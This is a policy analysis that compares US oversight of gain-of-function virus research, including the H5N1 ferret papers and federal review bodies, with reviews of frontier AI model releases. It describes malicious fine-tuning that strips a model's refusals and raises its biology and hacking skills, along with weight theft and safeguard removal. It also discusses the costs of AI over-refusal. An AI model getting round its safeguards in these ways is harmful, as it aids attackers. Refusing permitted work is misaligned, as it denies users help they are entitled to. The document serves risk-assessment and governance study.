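NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), two of Gryphon's staff, explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that missing data had forced them to give relative risks instead. They had identified human error as the largest source of risk, but found only one set of error rates measured directly in biological laboratories and borrowed the others mainly from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no comprehensive system for recording accidents in high-containment laboratories and, apparently, no count of those laboratories.

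Gryphon therefore mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, told the NSABB that an influenza virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 per cent of those infected would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any natural strain yet identified. Every other combination of traits carried less total risk than the 1918 virus.

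One section of the draft report did give an absolute figure for the risk. Assuming that three infections had gone unreported in 100 laboratories over 20 years, it estimated that an accident could start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, used Gryphon's numbers to calculate 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory per year from airborne bird flu research, less than a hundredth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate. Klotz, who favoured a ban on making such strains, objected to expressing risk as the number of years between events. On his figures, one laboratory would cause a pandemic about once in 5.6 million years, which sounds negligible, but he estimated that the pandemic would kill 90 million people even at a fatality rate of 5 per cent.

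Gryphon could not estimate how often someone would deliberately steal a virus and release it. Instead, it calculated how often someone would have to covertly infect a member of the public for the risk to match that from accidents, and found that once every 50 to 200 years would be enough. Given how often relevant thefts had occurred, Casagrande concluded that security deserved as much consideration as safety.

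*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* later turned this reasoning into a multiplier. It starts with an annual chance of 0.002 to 0.1 per cent, taken from Gryphon's work, that US research would cause an accidental pandemic. It doubles that figure to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four to cover research in other countries, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 per cent. The doubling is no better established than Gryphon's judgement that accidents and misuse were about equally serious dangers.

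Gryphon also assessed what malicious readers might do with published results, which is the closest parallel to releasing a model's weights. It found that the remaining risk from information was minimal for influenza, because methods of producing the worrying traits were already in print, but significant for coronaviruses. In the formula, s1 was almost equal to s0 for influenza, and when the two are equal, the unknown m no longer matters.

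### What the NSABB did with the numbers

The NSABB's working group praised Gryphon's thoroughness but could use only part of the result. Its draft of the NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) treats a five- to tenfold or greater increase in risk as substantial, and a doubling as probably within the margin of uncertainty. The group warned that even a tenfold increase may not matter if the starting risk is tiny. It also noted that Gryphon's choice of the 1918 virus as the comparison for pandemic influenza made almost any modification look mild.

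The group saw no way to estimate how likely a malicious act was. Gryphon had not estimated the probability of the benefits either, so the group concluded that nobody could directly compare a proposed project's risks and benefits. Michael Selgelid's ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*, likewise notes that misuse is especially hard, if not impossible, to estimate with confidence, because no one can predict what malicious people will do.

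NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) records that the full board met on 24 May 2016 to discuss and finalise the report. The working group had proposed extra review for research that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent, followed by a funding decision on each project, but no limit on expected deaths. The next year, P3CO also defined a potential pandemic pathogen by high transmissibility and high virulence. Gryphon's numbers had helped identify the most dangerous kind of experiment, but reviewers still had to use their judgement on each proposal.

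The group also suggested a system for collecting data on laboratory incidents, which would have improved the next risk assessment. Ritterson and Casagrande noted that the January 2017 White House guidance did not address the gap.

The NSABB group reported Gryphon's finding that the most likely threats came from insiders with access to pathogens, or from outsiders working with them. Vetting users should lower m, but given this finding, a developer would be unwise to assume that m falls to zero.

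### Putting benefit into the sum

AI developers could work backwards, as Gryphon did. Suppose the public model in the example also saves 20 lives a year by speeding up medical research. If each successful attack kills 1,000 people, harm equals benefit when one user in a million is an attacker. The developer then only has to judge whether the true share of attackers is higher or lower, though it still needs a defensible figure for the benefit.

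The size of the pool, N, partly cancels out of this comparison because it multiplies both the benefit and the expected harm. If each user brings an average benefit of b, a release does more good than harm when b is greater than m × (s1 − s0) × H. Cutting a random 99.9 per cent of users would remove 99.9 per cent of both the expected harm and the benefit.

A vetted pool is better when most of the benefit comes from the people inside it. That is plausible for advanced virology, which few members of the public need, but much less so for writing code. Total risk still matters if some harms are so severe that a society will not accept even a small chance of them, whatever the average benefit.

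Benefit, like harm, has to be measured against what would have happened otherwise. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that funders should compare risky influenza research with what the same money could achieve elsewhere, such as work on a universal vaccine. When Anthropic diverted harmless biology questions from Fable 5 to an older model, users were interrupted and lost whatever Fable 5's answer would have added to the older model's. Users who were refused an answer and had no alternative lost the whole benefit.

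### What restrictions have cost biology

M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the cost of the stricter select agent rules that followed the terrorist attacks of 2001. They counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. *Pathogen Security* gives their results:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (regulated) | 17 | 3 |
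| Ebola virus (regulated) | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on select agents had become two to five times less efficient. But the number of papers per dollar also fell by about a third for *Klebsiella*, which the rules did not cover. If it had fallen at the same rate for anthrax and Ebola, researchers would have produced about 11 papers per million dollars on anthrax and nine on Ebola. On this comparison, the shortfall in actual output is large for anthrax and fairly modest for Ebola.

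Even the adjusted gap does not isolate the effect of regulation. Funding for research on these agents rose after 2001, and the number of papers published each year also rose markedly. *Pathogen Security* points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research being done. A new laboratory or a difficult animal study can use a lot of money without producing many papers.

The funding pause of October 2014 was narrow by comparison. It covered projects expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIAID sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about affected projects. Lipsitch and Inglesby found more than 250 active NIH projects with one of these viruses, or "coronavirus", in the title, so the letters concerned perhaps 7 per cent of such projects.

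Some of that 7 per cent was valuable. To study MERS in mice, researchers may first have to adapt the virus to make them ill, which makes it more harmful to mammals. Gryphon later judged that such animal models were critical for developing advanced treatments and vaccines against coronaviruses. By then, officials had exempted a few studies, including some on MERS. The pause lasted more than three years, until P3CO replaced it.

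NIH's suspensions of July 2025 affected more than twice as many projects and were less clearly aimed at pandemic viruses. Any project that NIH had not cleared by July 2026 had waited at least a year. A count of suspended projects does not measure the lost benefit, which depends on what the researchers would have found and whether others will find it instead. But a delay does more harm in a laboratory than on a hosted model, because Anthropic can restore access in a day, while a research group may have lost its staff and its animals.

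Restrictions can also push work elsewhere. Biosafety staff told Gillum and colleagues they feared research would move to less regulated places, at home or abroad. An AI user who meets too many refusals can likewise switch to an open-weight model with no monitoring. If the alternative is nearly as capable, the restriction reduces the benefit and the developer's ability to notice misuse, but hardly reduces the harm.

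### Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders

The calculation so far counts benefit and harm separately. In security, part of the benefit is that defenders learn to stop the attack itself. Suppose 1,000 attackers outside the user pool threaten the same targets, and better defences lower each one's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. That prevents 0.1 expected successful attacks, five times as many as the ten malicious users add in the first example.

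In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that publishing research can help people misuse a technology and help others prevent the misuse, and that the net effect depends on the field. It depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. It also depends on whether a solution exists, how much effort defenders put into finding it, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it. They warned AI researchers not to assume that the norms of computer security, which often favour disclosure, suit every kind of AI research.

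Software flaws usually meet the conditions that favor defenders. A software company can write one fix and send it to millions of machines within days. But a fix protects only those who install it. In 2017, attackers broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax through a flaw whose fix had been public for about two months, and took the data of roughly 147 million people. Disclosure is therefore riskier when the equipment is old and nobody updates it, or when attackers can turn an announced flaw into a working attack faster than most owners can respond.

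In biology, defenders are usually slower. A new vaccine has to be tested and manufactured, and then given to people one at a time. Supporters of the ferret experiments argued that knowing the mutations would help officials spot dangerous viruses early and prepare vaccines. The CDC did send teams to Cambodia after finding such mutations in H5N1 samples there. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that nobody knew whether strains with these mutations were more dangerous than others. The influenza virus that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning mutations, so a search for that mutation might have drawn attention away from the virus.

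Some biological knowledge, however, helps defenders more than attackers. Gryphon looked at experiments that make influenza viruses grow better in the laboratory. Vaccine manufacturers need high yields, and the NSABB group considered improving them the clearest unique benefit of any gain-of-function work. Attackers gain little from these experiments because existing strains already grow well enough to start an outbreak.

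The balance of harm and benefit can therefore differ between two abilities of the same AI model. Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 find software flaws but not exploit them fits Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning fairly well, since a defender has to find a flaw before fixing it. A model that predicts how a virus could escape current vaccines gives attackers and vaccine designers the same information, but the designers may need months to turn it into protection.

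## When review happens: the bird flu papers and the release of weights

Weighing harm against benefit is useful only while someone can still act on the answer. The review of the 2011 H5N1 bird flu studies is biology's best-known example of a review that came after most of the decisions had been made. By the time a biosecurity panel examined the studies, the researchers had made the viruses, and one researcher had described the results at a conference.

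### Two finished experiments

H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed roughly 60 per cent of those with confirmed infections. It did not spread easily between people, and two teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier led one in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo, led the other. NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, funded both. Each team produced a virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as stand-ins for humans.

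Fouchier presented his findings in Malta in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014), written from the viewpoint of a retired judge who sat on the NSABB, describes how the manuscripts then reached the White House's national security staff. The staff referred their concerns to the health department, which asked the NSABB for advice. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that the country had no general policy at the time on creating or enhancing potential pandemic pathogens.

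The Fink committee had warned in 2004 about experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily, and the NSABB had proposed similar categories of concern in 2007. Ehrlich argues that the two bird flu studies "undoubtedly should have been highlighted" long before the papers were ready. Reviewers could then have questioned the design and agreed on a plan for announcing unexpected results.

In the autumn of 2011 the board could only advise on how much to publish, and it had no legal power to enforce its advice. After hundreds of hours of closed discussion, it recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. NIH announced the recommendation on 20 December. The board's members were unanimous, and in their statement, which appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives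 on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

### Geneva, and the reversal in March

The recommendation assumed that health officials and qualified researchers could still get the missing details, but no channel for sharing them existed. On 16 and 17 February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under tight security and concluded that redaction would not work. Some pointed out that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing parts because the methods were not new. The group preferred full publication, but only after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public.

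CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that two prominent Americans did not support that preference: Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID. The participants included Fouchier, Kawaoka and editors from both journals. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that having so many scientists in the room would tilt the group against restrictions, as would the WHO's wish to protect a fragile agreement under which countries share influenza viruses. Sandman's point about the membership is fair, but it does not answer the practical objection that experts could fill in the gaps.

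The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, new unpublished data and a classified briefing. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific revision.

The split was partly over facts. The majority thought the revised papers did not show how to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. The minority thought Fouchier's did, and that someone could misuse it soon. The two sides also disagreed about whether the findings would help surveillance or distract from it. All 18 voters had read the same manuscript and could question its author.

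On 20 April, NIH's director announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board's advice, The Scientist reported. The papers came out in May and June, according to CIDRAP News' *H5N1 researchers question proposed HHS funding framework* (2012).

The late review arguably worked, since the board changed its mind when it got better information. The board also had actual results to examine, which a reviewer of a grant proposal never has. But its only real alternative to publication was redaction, and nobody had built the system that redaction required.

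### From the manuscript to the grant

The researchers did more to stop further experiments than the board could. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and in experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. NIH and other US agencies agreed to observe it. The pause lasted a year. According to Epstein, the 39 signatories and one newcomer ended it in January 2013, when they judged that some countries had met its aims.

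A moratorium can prevent new experiments, but it doesn't eliminate viruses that have already been made. The Geneva group thought the modified strains were useful for research and surveillance, saw no purpose in destroying them, and left them in the two laboratories.

Meanwhile, the US government moved review to an earlier stage. It issued its first DURC policy during the March meeting. Epstein notes that this policy would have caught both studies at the proposal stage, because its list of agents included H5N1 and its list of effects included increased transmissibility. In February 2013 the health department added a stricter framework for proposals expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Officials above the funding agency had to approve each proposal, and it had to meet seven conditions, including that there was no safer way to answer the question.

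The condition Epstein considers most important is that the virus had to be able to arise through natural evolution. If it could not, research to prepare for it would have little benefit, and the laboratory would be the only likely source of an outbreak.

Earlier review might not have stopped either study, however. Amy Patterson of NIH said that both would probably have cleared the 2013 framework, according to CIDRAP News' *Feds unveil new policies for 'dual-use' H5N1 research* (2013). She expected the framework to prompt more thought beforehand and to delay proposals that needed the fuller review by three or four weeks. Because the 2011 review came so late, the government still lost its chance to shape the work and prepare for the results.

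The July 2026 policy places checks at several stages of a project. Researchers must assess their own proposals before they apply for funding. For potential DGOF research, the federal review body should give its recommendation before any funding, within 90 days where practicable. A local committee checks each funded project at least once a year, and the researchers must halt if the danger grows. Safeguards can include telling a journal about the work before submitting the manuscript. The journal's own review is the weakest check, since the U.S. Government suggests only that editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual.

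### The stages of a model's release

An AI developer makes a similar series of choices. The table shows what the developer knows at each stage and what it can still undo.

| Stage | Nearest stage in biology | What the developer knows | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Proposal | Which subjects the data cover, but only a forecast of the resulting abilities | Everything, at little cost |
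| Training | Experiment | How partly trained versions score on tests | It can stop or retrain, but loses the computing already spent |
| Internal use | Holding the virus in the laboratory | What staff and testers find, including with safeguards off | Staff access, but not a theft |
| Limited release | Sharing results with chosen colleagues | What selected users do with the model | Their access, but not the answers they already have |
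| Hosted release | No close match | How the public uses and misuses it | Access and safeguards, but not earlier answers |
| Release of weights | Publication | What tests showed beforehand, and later what outsiders choose to report | Almost nothing |

In biology, reviewers learn more about a study as they lose ways to change it. A funder can redesign an experiment but has to guess the result. By the time an editor sees the result, the only choices are to publish the paper, cut parts of it or reject it. Hosting a model eases this trade-off. A virologist can't publish a paper provisionally, but a developer can watch millions of people use a hosted model and still change its safeguards or withdraw it, as the recall of Fable 5 in 2026 showed.

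Intervening early in AI development takes little effort, but it is hard to know how well it will work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models given safety training afterwards. This suggests that a developer can limit what a model's future owners can teach it.

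OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. The company filtered out hazardous biological text and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. They found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than would be expected from its general ability. The two results are compatible, since a model trained half as often on a subject can still learn it. But a developer that relies on filtering also needs to test the finished model.

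Governments have mostly focused on later stages. For example, the US government's 30-day window for reviewing covered frontier models comes after the developer has built the model.

### Why published weights resemble a published paper

A company can release the weights of a hosted model at any time, but it cannot recall them afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. The framework has some credibility with open developers because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open models.

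Weights are harder to control than a paper in two respects. First, anyone who obtains them can change them, so one person can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy with everyone else. Second, a developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Every product built on the model keeps the flaw until its maker updates it. The developer also can no longer monitor for misuse, so it may never learn that a correction is needed.

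The largest open models are less accessible than this implies. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and skill, so for now the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. That protection will weaken as hardware gets cheaper.

Permanence also has benefits. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can keep patient data there, and no supplier can withdraw the model. Researchers can repeat one another's experiments, and some studies of how models work internally require the weights.

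Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set the triggers for concern lower before an open release than before a hosted one. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that testing has missed a dangerous ability, which would do a fixed amount of harm each month. A developer that hosts the model notices after three months and blocks the ability. If the weights are public, the harm continues for three years, until defences catch up. The expected harm from the open release is therefore 12 times as great. To reduce it to the hosted level, the developer would need tests that cut the chance of a miss to about 0.4 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and they leave out the extra harm people can do each month once they have removed the safeguards.

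### Testing the version an attacker would make

Developers used to assess open models largely by checking how often they refused dangerous requests. That tests the model as released, but an attacker will use an altered version. OpenAI therefore made altered versions of gpt-oss itself before deciding whether to publish the model. It had postponed the release in July 2025 over safety concerns, as Özcan and colleagues noted at the time.

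Wallace and colleagues call the method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using hacking competitions.

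They compared the results with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" threshold, and with leading open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

| Comparison | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| o3, on OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on tacit knowledge, worse on the rest |
| o3, on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same on average |
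| DeepSeek's model with a browser, on SecureBio's tests | About 3 to 5 points better |
| Human experts, on finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse |
| o3, on cybersecurity | Worse overall |

OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that, on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The company released gpt-oss but not the altered versions.

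This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because it concerns the model the public could eventually have. In both this test and the ferret experiments, researchers made a more dangerous version of something to learn whether such a version could arise elsewhere.

However, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's leading closed model on tests of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The rating of gpt-oss as below High therefore depended on how OpenAI had rated o3. The comparison with open models probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same malicious training.

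The result also covers only the methods available in August 2025. An attacker can apply better methods to the same weights later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists other ways to alter a model, such as editing its weights directly or deleting parts of it, and notes that there is little shared infrastructure for testing them. There is also no agreement about which alterations a worst-case test should include.

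Other developers have been slow to report tests like these. The same list of open problems, posted in August 2026, named gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer was known to have published such results before release. The list may have missed recent models. Recommendations to run these tests are now common, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for testing under malicious fine-tuning. A developer that skips this step has measured only the safeguards of the original model, and an attacker will use a modified one.

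### Releasing in steps

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, when its main worry was that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. In February it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November, after reporting that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the largest version.

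The delay gave OpenAI and its partners nine months to study the smaller models. But each release was irreversible, and the evidence from one version did not necessarily apply to a stronger one. The copy also showed that a developer can delay a capability only until others can reproduce it. GPT-2 is weak by today's standards, so its harmless record is little evidence about the risk of releasing a current model's weights.

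Özcan and colleagues proposed a different kind of staging in a report written in July 2025 and posted in February 2026. Their steps depend on what testing shows about a model's risk:

- **Open download** remains the norm for most models.
- **Verified download** gives the weights of a riskier but scientifically valuable model to approved researchers only, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data.
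- **A sandbox** lets people experiment with a model on a controlled system without obtaining the weights.
- **No release** applies if none of these is safe.

The scheme avoids a choice between publishing everything and sharing nothing, which is roughly the choice the NSABB faced in 2012. Its weak point is the verified download. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online. One careless or dishonest recipient can make a restricted release public, so a developer should approve such a download only if it could tolerate a leak. The sandbox avoids this problem because its operator can close it.

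A developer could also host a model for several months before publishing the weights and look for misuse during that time. This would reveal abilities that its own testers had missed. Finding no misuse would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though, because people who intend harm have reason to avoid a service that records their requests and wait until they can download the weights.

### Danger before release

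Critics of release reviews object that some risks arise before release. In the H5N1 case, a lab accident could have happened before anyone read either paper. A model can also do damage while only its developer has it. An employee might misuse it, it might behave in ways its developer did not intend, or an outsider might steal the weights.

The objection is right about theft. Stolen weights are as far beyond the developer's control as published ones, and nobody will have reviewed their release. The thief may keep them private, which limits the number of users, but has already shown a willingness to break the law. Worst-case testing adds to this danger because it produces a version that has no safeguards and has been trained further in dangerous subjects. The company needs to protect that version at least as well as the original.

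The objection is weaker for misuse by ordinary users. If 5,000 employees can use a model before release and ten million people can use it afterward, the number of potential users grows 2,000-fold on release day. The company also knows its employees but knows little about most of the public. A review before release is well timed for this risk if it happens early enough to change the decision.

Developers therefore also need an earlier check, ideally when training ends and before staff begin to use the model widely. This check would address different questions, namely how secure the weights are and what the model can do without supervision. California's SB 53 already covers part of this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers could also adopt a version of biology's duty to halt. If a partly trained model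 unexpectedly crossed a threshold, the developer could pause training until its security matched the new ability, although the dangerous model would already exist, as the viruses did when researchers paused their work in 2012.

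## Who decides: advisory boards, funders, companies and security agencies

Even a well-timed review achieves little if the reviewers see only part of the evidence or nobody has to act on their findings. Review bodies in biology and AI differ in who sits on them, who appoints the members, whether they can say no, what they see and what they publish. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, judges oversight by similar criteria and has applied them to nuclear safety and to oil and gas. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) lists these criteria as the ability to carry out reviews, technical expertise, independence, disclosure of key information and the authority to enforce requirements.

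| Body in biology | Who sits on it | Who appoints it | Can it say no? | What it sees | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution's review committee (2026 policy) | At least five people with relevant expertise | The research institution | Yes | The whole proposal | Nothing required |
| NSABB | Outside experts, with federal officials attending | The US health secretary | No | Whatever the government refers to it, including secret material | Reports and votes |
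| P3CO review group | Unnamed federal officials | The health department | No | Proposals that funders refer | Short summaries |
| WHO smallpox committee | Scientists and health officials from several countries | The WHO's director-general | It advises the WHO, which can | Plans for work with live smallpox virus | Meeting reports |
| Independent third-party review body (2026 policy) | Officials and experts in 13 listed fields | Federal funding agencies | Unclear | Full risk assessments, and a sample of "no" declarations | An annual report |

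### Researchers and their institutions

Under the July 2026 policy, the lead researcher on a federal life-science proposal is the first to judge the work, and must declare in writing whether it is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research or potentially so. An official at the institution certifies that the application is truthful, and the funding agency checks the declaration again if it is considering funding the work.

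Researchers understand their own experiments better than any outsider, but answering "yes" means more work and delay for them. They and their institution's committee must write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. If the funder remains interested, they must write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, then wait perhaps three months for a federal review. Answering "no" adds no work unless somebody challenges the answer, although researchers who deliberately answer falsely can lose their federal funding.

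The institution's committee should catch honest mistakes. The U.S. Government bars committee members from reviewing research in which they have a conflict of interest, but the institution that appoints them also receives the grant. The policy encourages institutions to include members of the local community but does not require it. The policy is also inconsistent about which institutions need a committee. One passage requires a committee at institutions that propose or support federally funded research with the potential to be DGOF, while another requires one at every institution that receives federal life-science money, by mid-January 2027.

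Local committees have real power over funding. NIH officials told GAO that NIH would not fund a proposal unless the institution's own committee had approved it (*High Risk Research*, 2026).

The older local biosafety committees have also become easier to scrutinise. Since June 2025, NIH has published their membership lists and expected institutions to post the minutes of committee meetings online. In a draft policy of August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed to stop collecting the lists each year and have each institution keep a current one on its own website. Neighbours of a laboratory could still find out who reviews its work, but anyone studying committees nationwide would have to collect the names from each institution's site.

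### Expert advisers

The NSABB has more expertise than most local committees and is more independent of the laboratory, but it can only advise. It also depends on the government to send it research to review, as the government did with the H5N1 papers.

The government also controls who sits on the board. In July 2014, amid alarm over accidents at federal laboratories, NIH removed 11 long-serving members at once. A board whose members can be removed by a funder is not fully independent of that funder, though the removals don't show that NIH wanted different advice.

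The NSABB's main strength is that it publishes its reasoning, including criticism of the agency that runs it. In 2016 it recommended that the government find ways to oversee the riskiest gain-of-function research, regardless of who funded it. In 2022 NIH asked it to examine the P3CO system, and its draft findings were critical, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against gain-of-function research, but the main complaint, that NIH referred few projects for closer review, matches the official figures.

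The World Health Organization's smallpox committee has a narrower job. In 1999 the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, asked for a group of experts to decide what research still required live smallpox virus. The committee has since reviewed proposals from the two official smallpox laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The WHO cannot punish either country for ignoring the committee, but the committee knows whose work to examine because there are only two laboratories.

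That arrangement works only while nobody else can make the virus. The committee had no authority over horsepox, and David Evans told it about his synthetic horsepox after he had made it. An international reviewer of frontier AI would have the same advantage as long as only a few companies could train the most capable models, and would lose it when somebody published the weights of a comparable model.

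### P3CO: four projects in seven years

P3CO added a second review to the funder's ordinary one. An agency such as NIH first decided whether a proposal was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, it sent the proposal to a review group in the health department. The group applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the laboratory could respond quickly to an accident. The group then advised the funding agency, which did not have to follow the advice.

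By September 2022 the group had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza and all from NIAID. Two were bird flu projects that NIH had first funded in 2013 and had to pause in 2014. The group let them continue in 2018. It judged the third acceptable with extra safeguards, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

The total had risen to four by July 2025. According to GAO, researchers changed three of the projects or removed parts of them to make them acceptable for funding, and the fourth received no money. But Reason reported in September 2025 that the panel had let almost every experiment go ahead unchanged. GAO's account is more reliable because it draws on the health department's record of each project. Judging by that record, the panel's advice had an effect even though it was not binding.

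The more serious problem is how few projects reached the group. NIH told GAO that it supported 200 to 300 projects and proposals a year involving the agents on the DURC list. Most of them would not have enhanced a pandemic pathogen, so far fewer should have been referred, but an outsider cannot tell whether the right number was four or forty.

NIAID's procedure partly explains the low figure. If its own committee thought a proposal needed the department's review, the researchers could go through the review, change or drop the part that triggered it, or submit something new. Researchers who dropped a risky experiment at that stage did roughly what the policy was meant to achieve, but were never counted. The funder therefore also made many of the important decisions in private, before the group saw anything.

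In its 2023 report, GAO identified the phrase "reasonably anticipated" as the weak point. The department had given funders no standard for interpreting it, so two agencies could read it differently, and the department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. GAO also wanted the department to tell the public more about the review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, this included who takes part and what expertise they have. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with these two recommendations, and by December 2025 it had carried out neither.

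P3CO also covered only one department. The 2017 White House guidance applied to all federal funders, but only the health department developed and released a review process, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The new federal reviewer

The 2026 policy replaces the P3CO group with a single independent third-party review body (ITPRB), which reviews potential DGOF research for every federal funder. It must confirm that its members have no conflicts of interest and must provide their names, although the policy does not specify to whom. The health department calls the body "public-facing", which suggests that it will publish the names. Intelligence, defence and law-enforcement agencies must have a chance to share what they know about a proposal.

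The ITPRB normally aims to finish a review within 90 days, or within 30 if a department head successfully requests a faster one. Faster reviews are available only for research that responds to a declared health or farming emergency or is critical to national security. Each year, the ITPRB must publish a report on its recommendations, leaving out anything that would compromise security, business secrets or personal information.

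The ITPRB's most useful new power is to check work that nobody referred to it. Each year it may audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of researchers' "no" declarations, though the policy sets no minimum. If it uses the whole allowance, a mistaken declaration has a one-in-four chance of being audited, and a researcher who makes the same mistake four years running has about a 68 per cent chance of at least one audit. The ITPRB could also use the audits to estimate how often researchers get the answer wrong, which nobody could do under P3CO. For example, if it audited 1,000 of 4,000 declarations and found five errors, there would probably be about 20 errors in total.

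It is less clear whether the ITPRB can block funding. The policy's summary table allows funding for potential DGOF research only after the ITPRB's "review and recommendation" that the research does not meet the definition of DGOF. Elsewhere, the policy says the ITPRB makes a recommendation "to inform the funding agency's decisions". A funder that ignored a negative recommendation would probably be breaking the ban on DGOF research, but the policy never states that the recommendation is binding.

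The body is also less independent than its name suggests, because the funding agencies set it up and federal officials sit on it. In March 2025, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills for an independent board that would approve federal funding for high-risk life-science research. A board created by statute would be harder to abolish, whereas a later president can withdraw the 2026 policy as easily as President Trump set aside the 2024 policy.

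The agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the ITPRB. By early December there was no public sign of a charter, a list of members or an announcement of its creation. The agencies may have missed the deadline or met it without saying so.

The delay matters because the suspended projects stay on hold until the new system is in place. Federally funded biology research therefore stops when no one is available to review it, whereas a company can usually release a new AI model even if the government has no reviewer ready.

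### Who reviews a frontier model

Five kinds of reviewer examine frontier models in the United States and Britain. The first is the developer's own safety committee. Two are government testing offices, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the UK AI Security Institute. Some developers also let outside evaluators work inside the company. Since June 2026, a group of US security agencies has also had a role under Executive Order 14409.

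| Reviewer in AI | Who does the work | Who appoints them | Can they say no? | What they see | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety committee | Senior staff, sometimes with board members above them | The company | Yes, if its leaders agree | Potentially everything | What the company chooses or the law requires |
| CAISI | Government scientists | The Commerce Department | No | Models that companies agree to share | Nothing guaranteed |
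| UK AI Security Institute | Government researchers | The British government | No | Models that companies agree to share, sometimes with safeguards off | Selected results |
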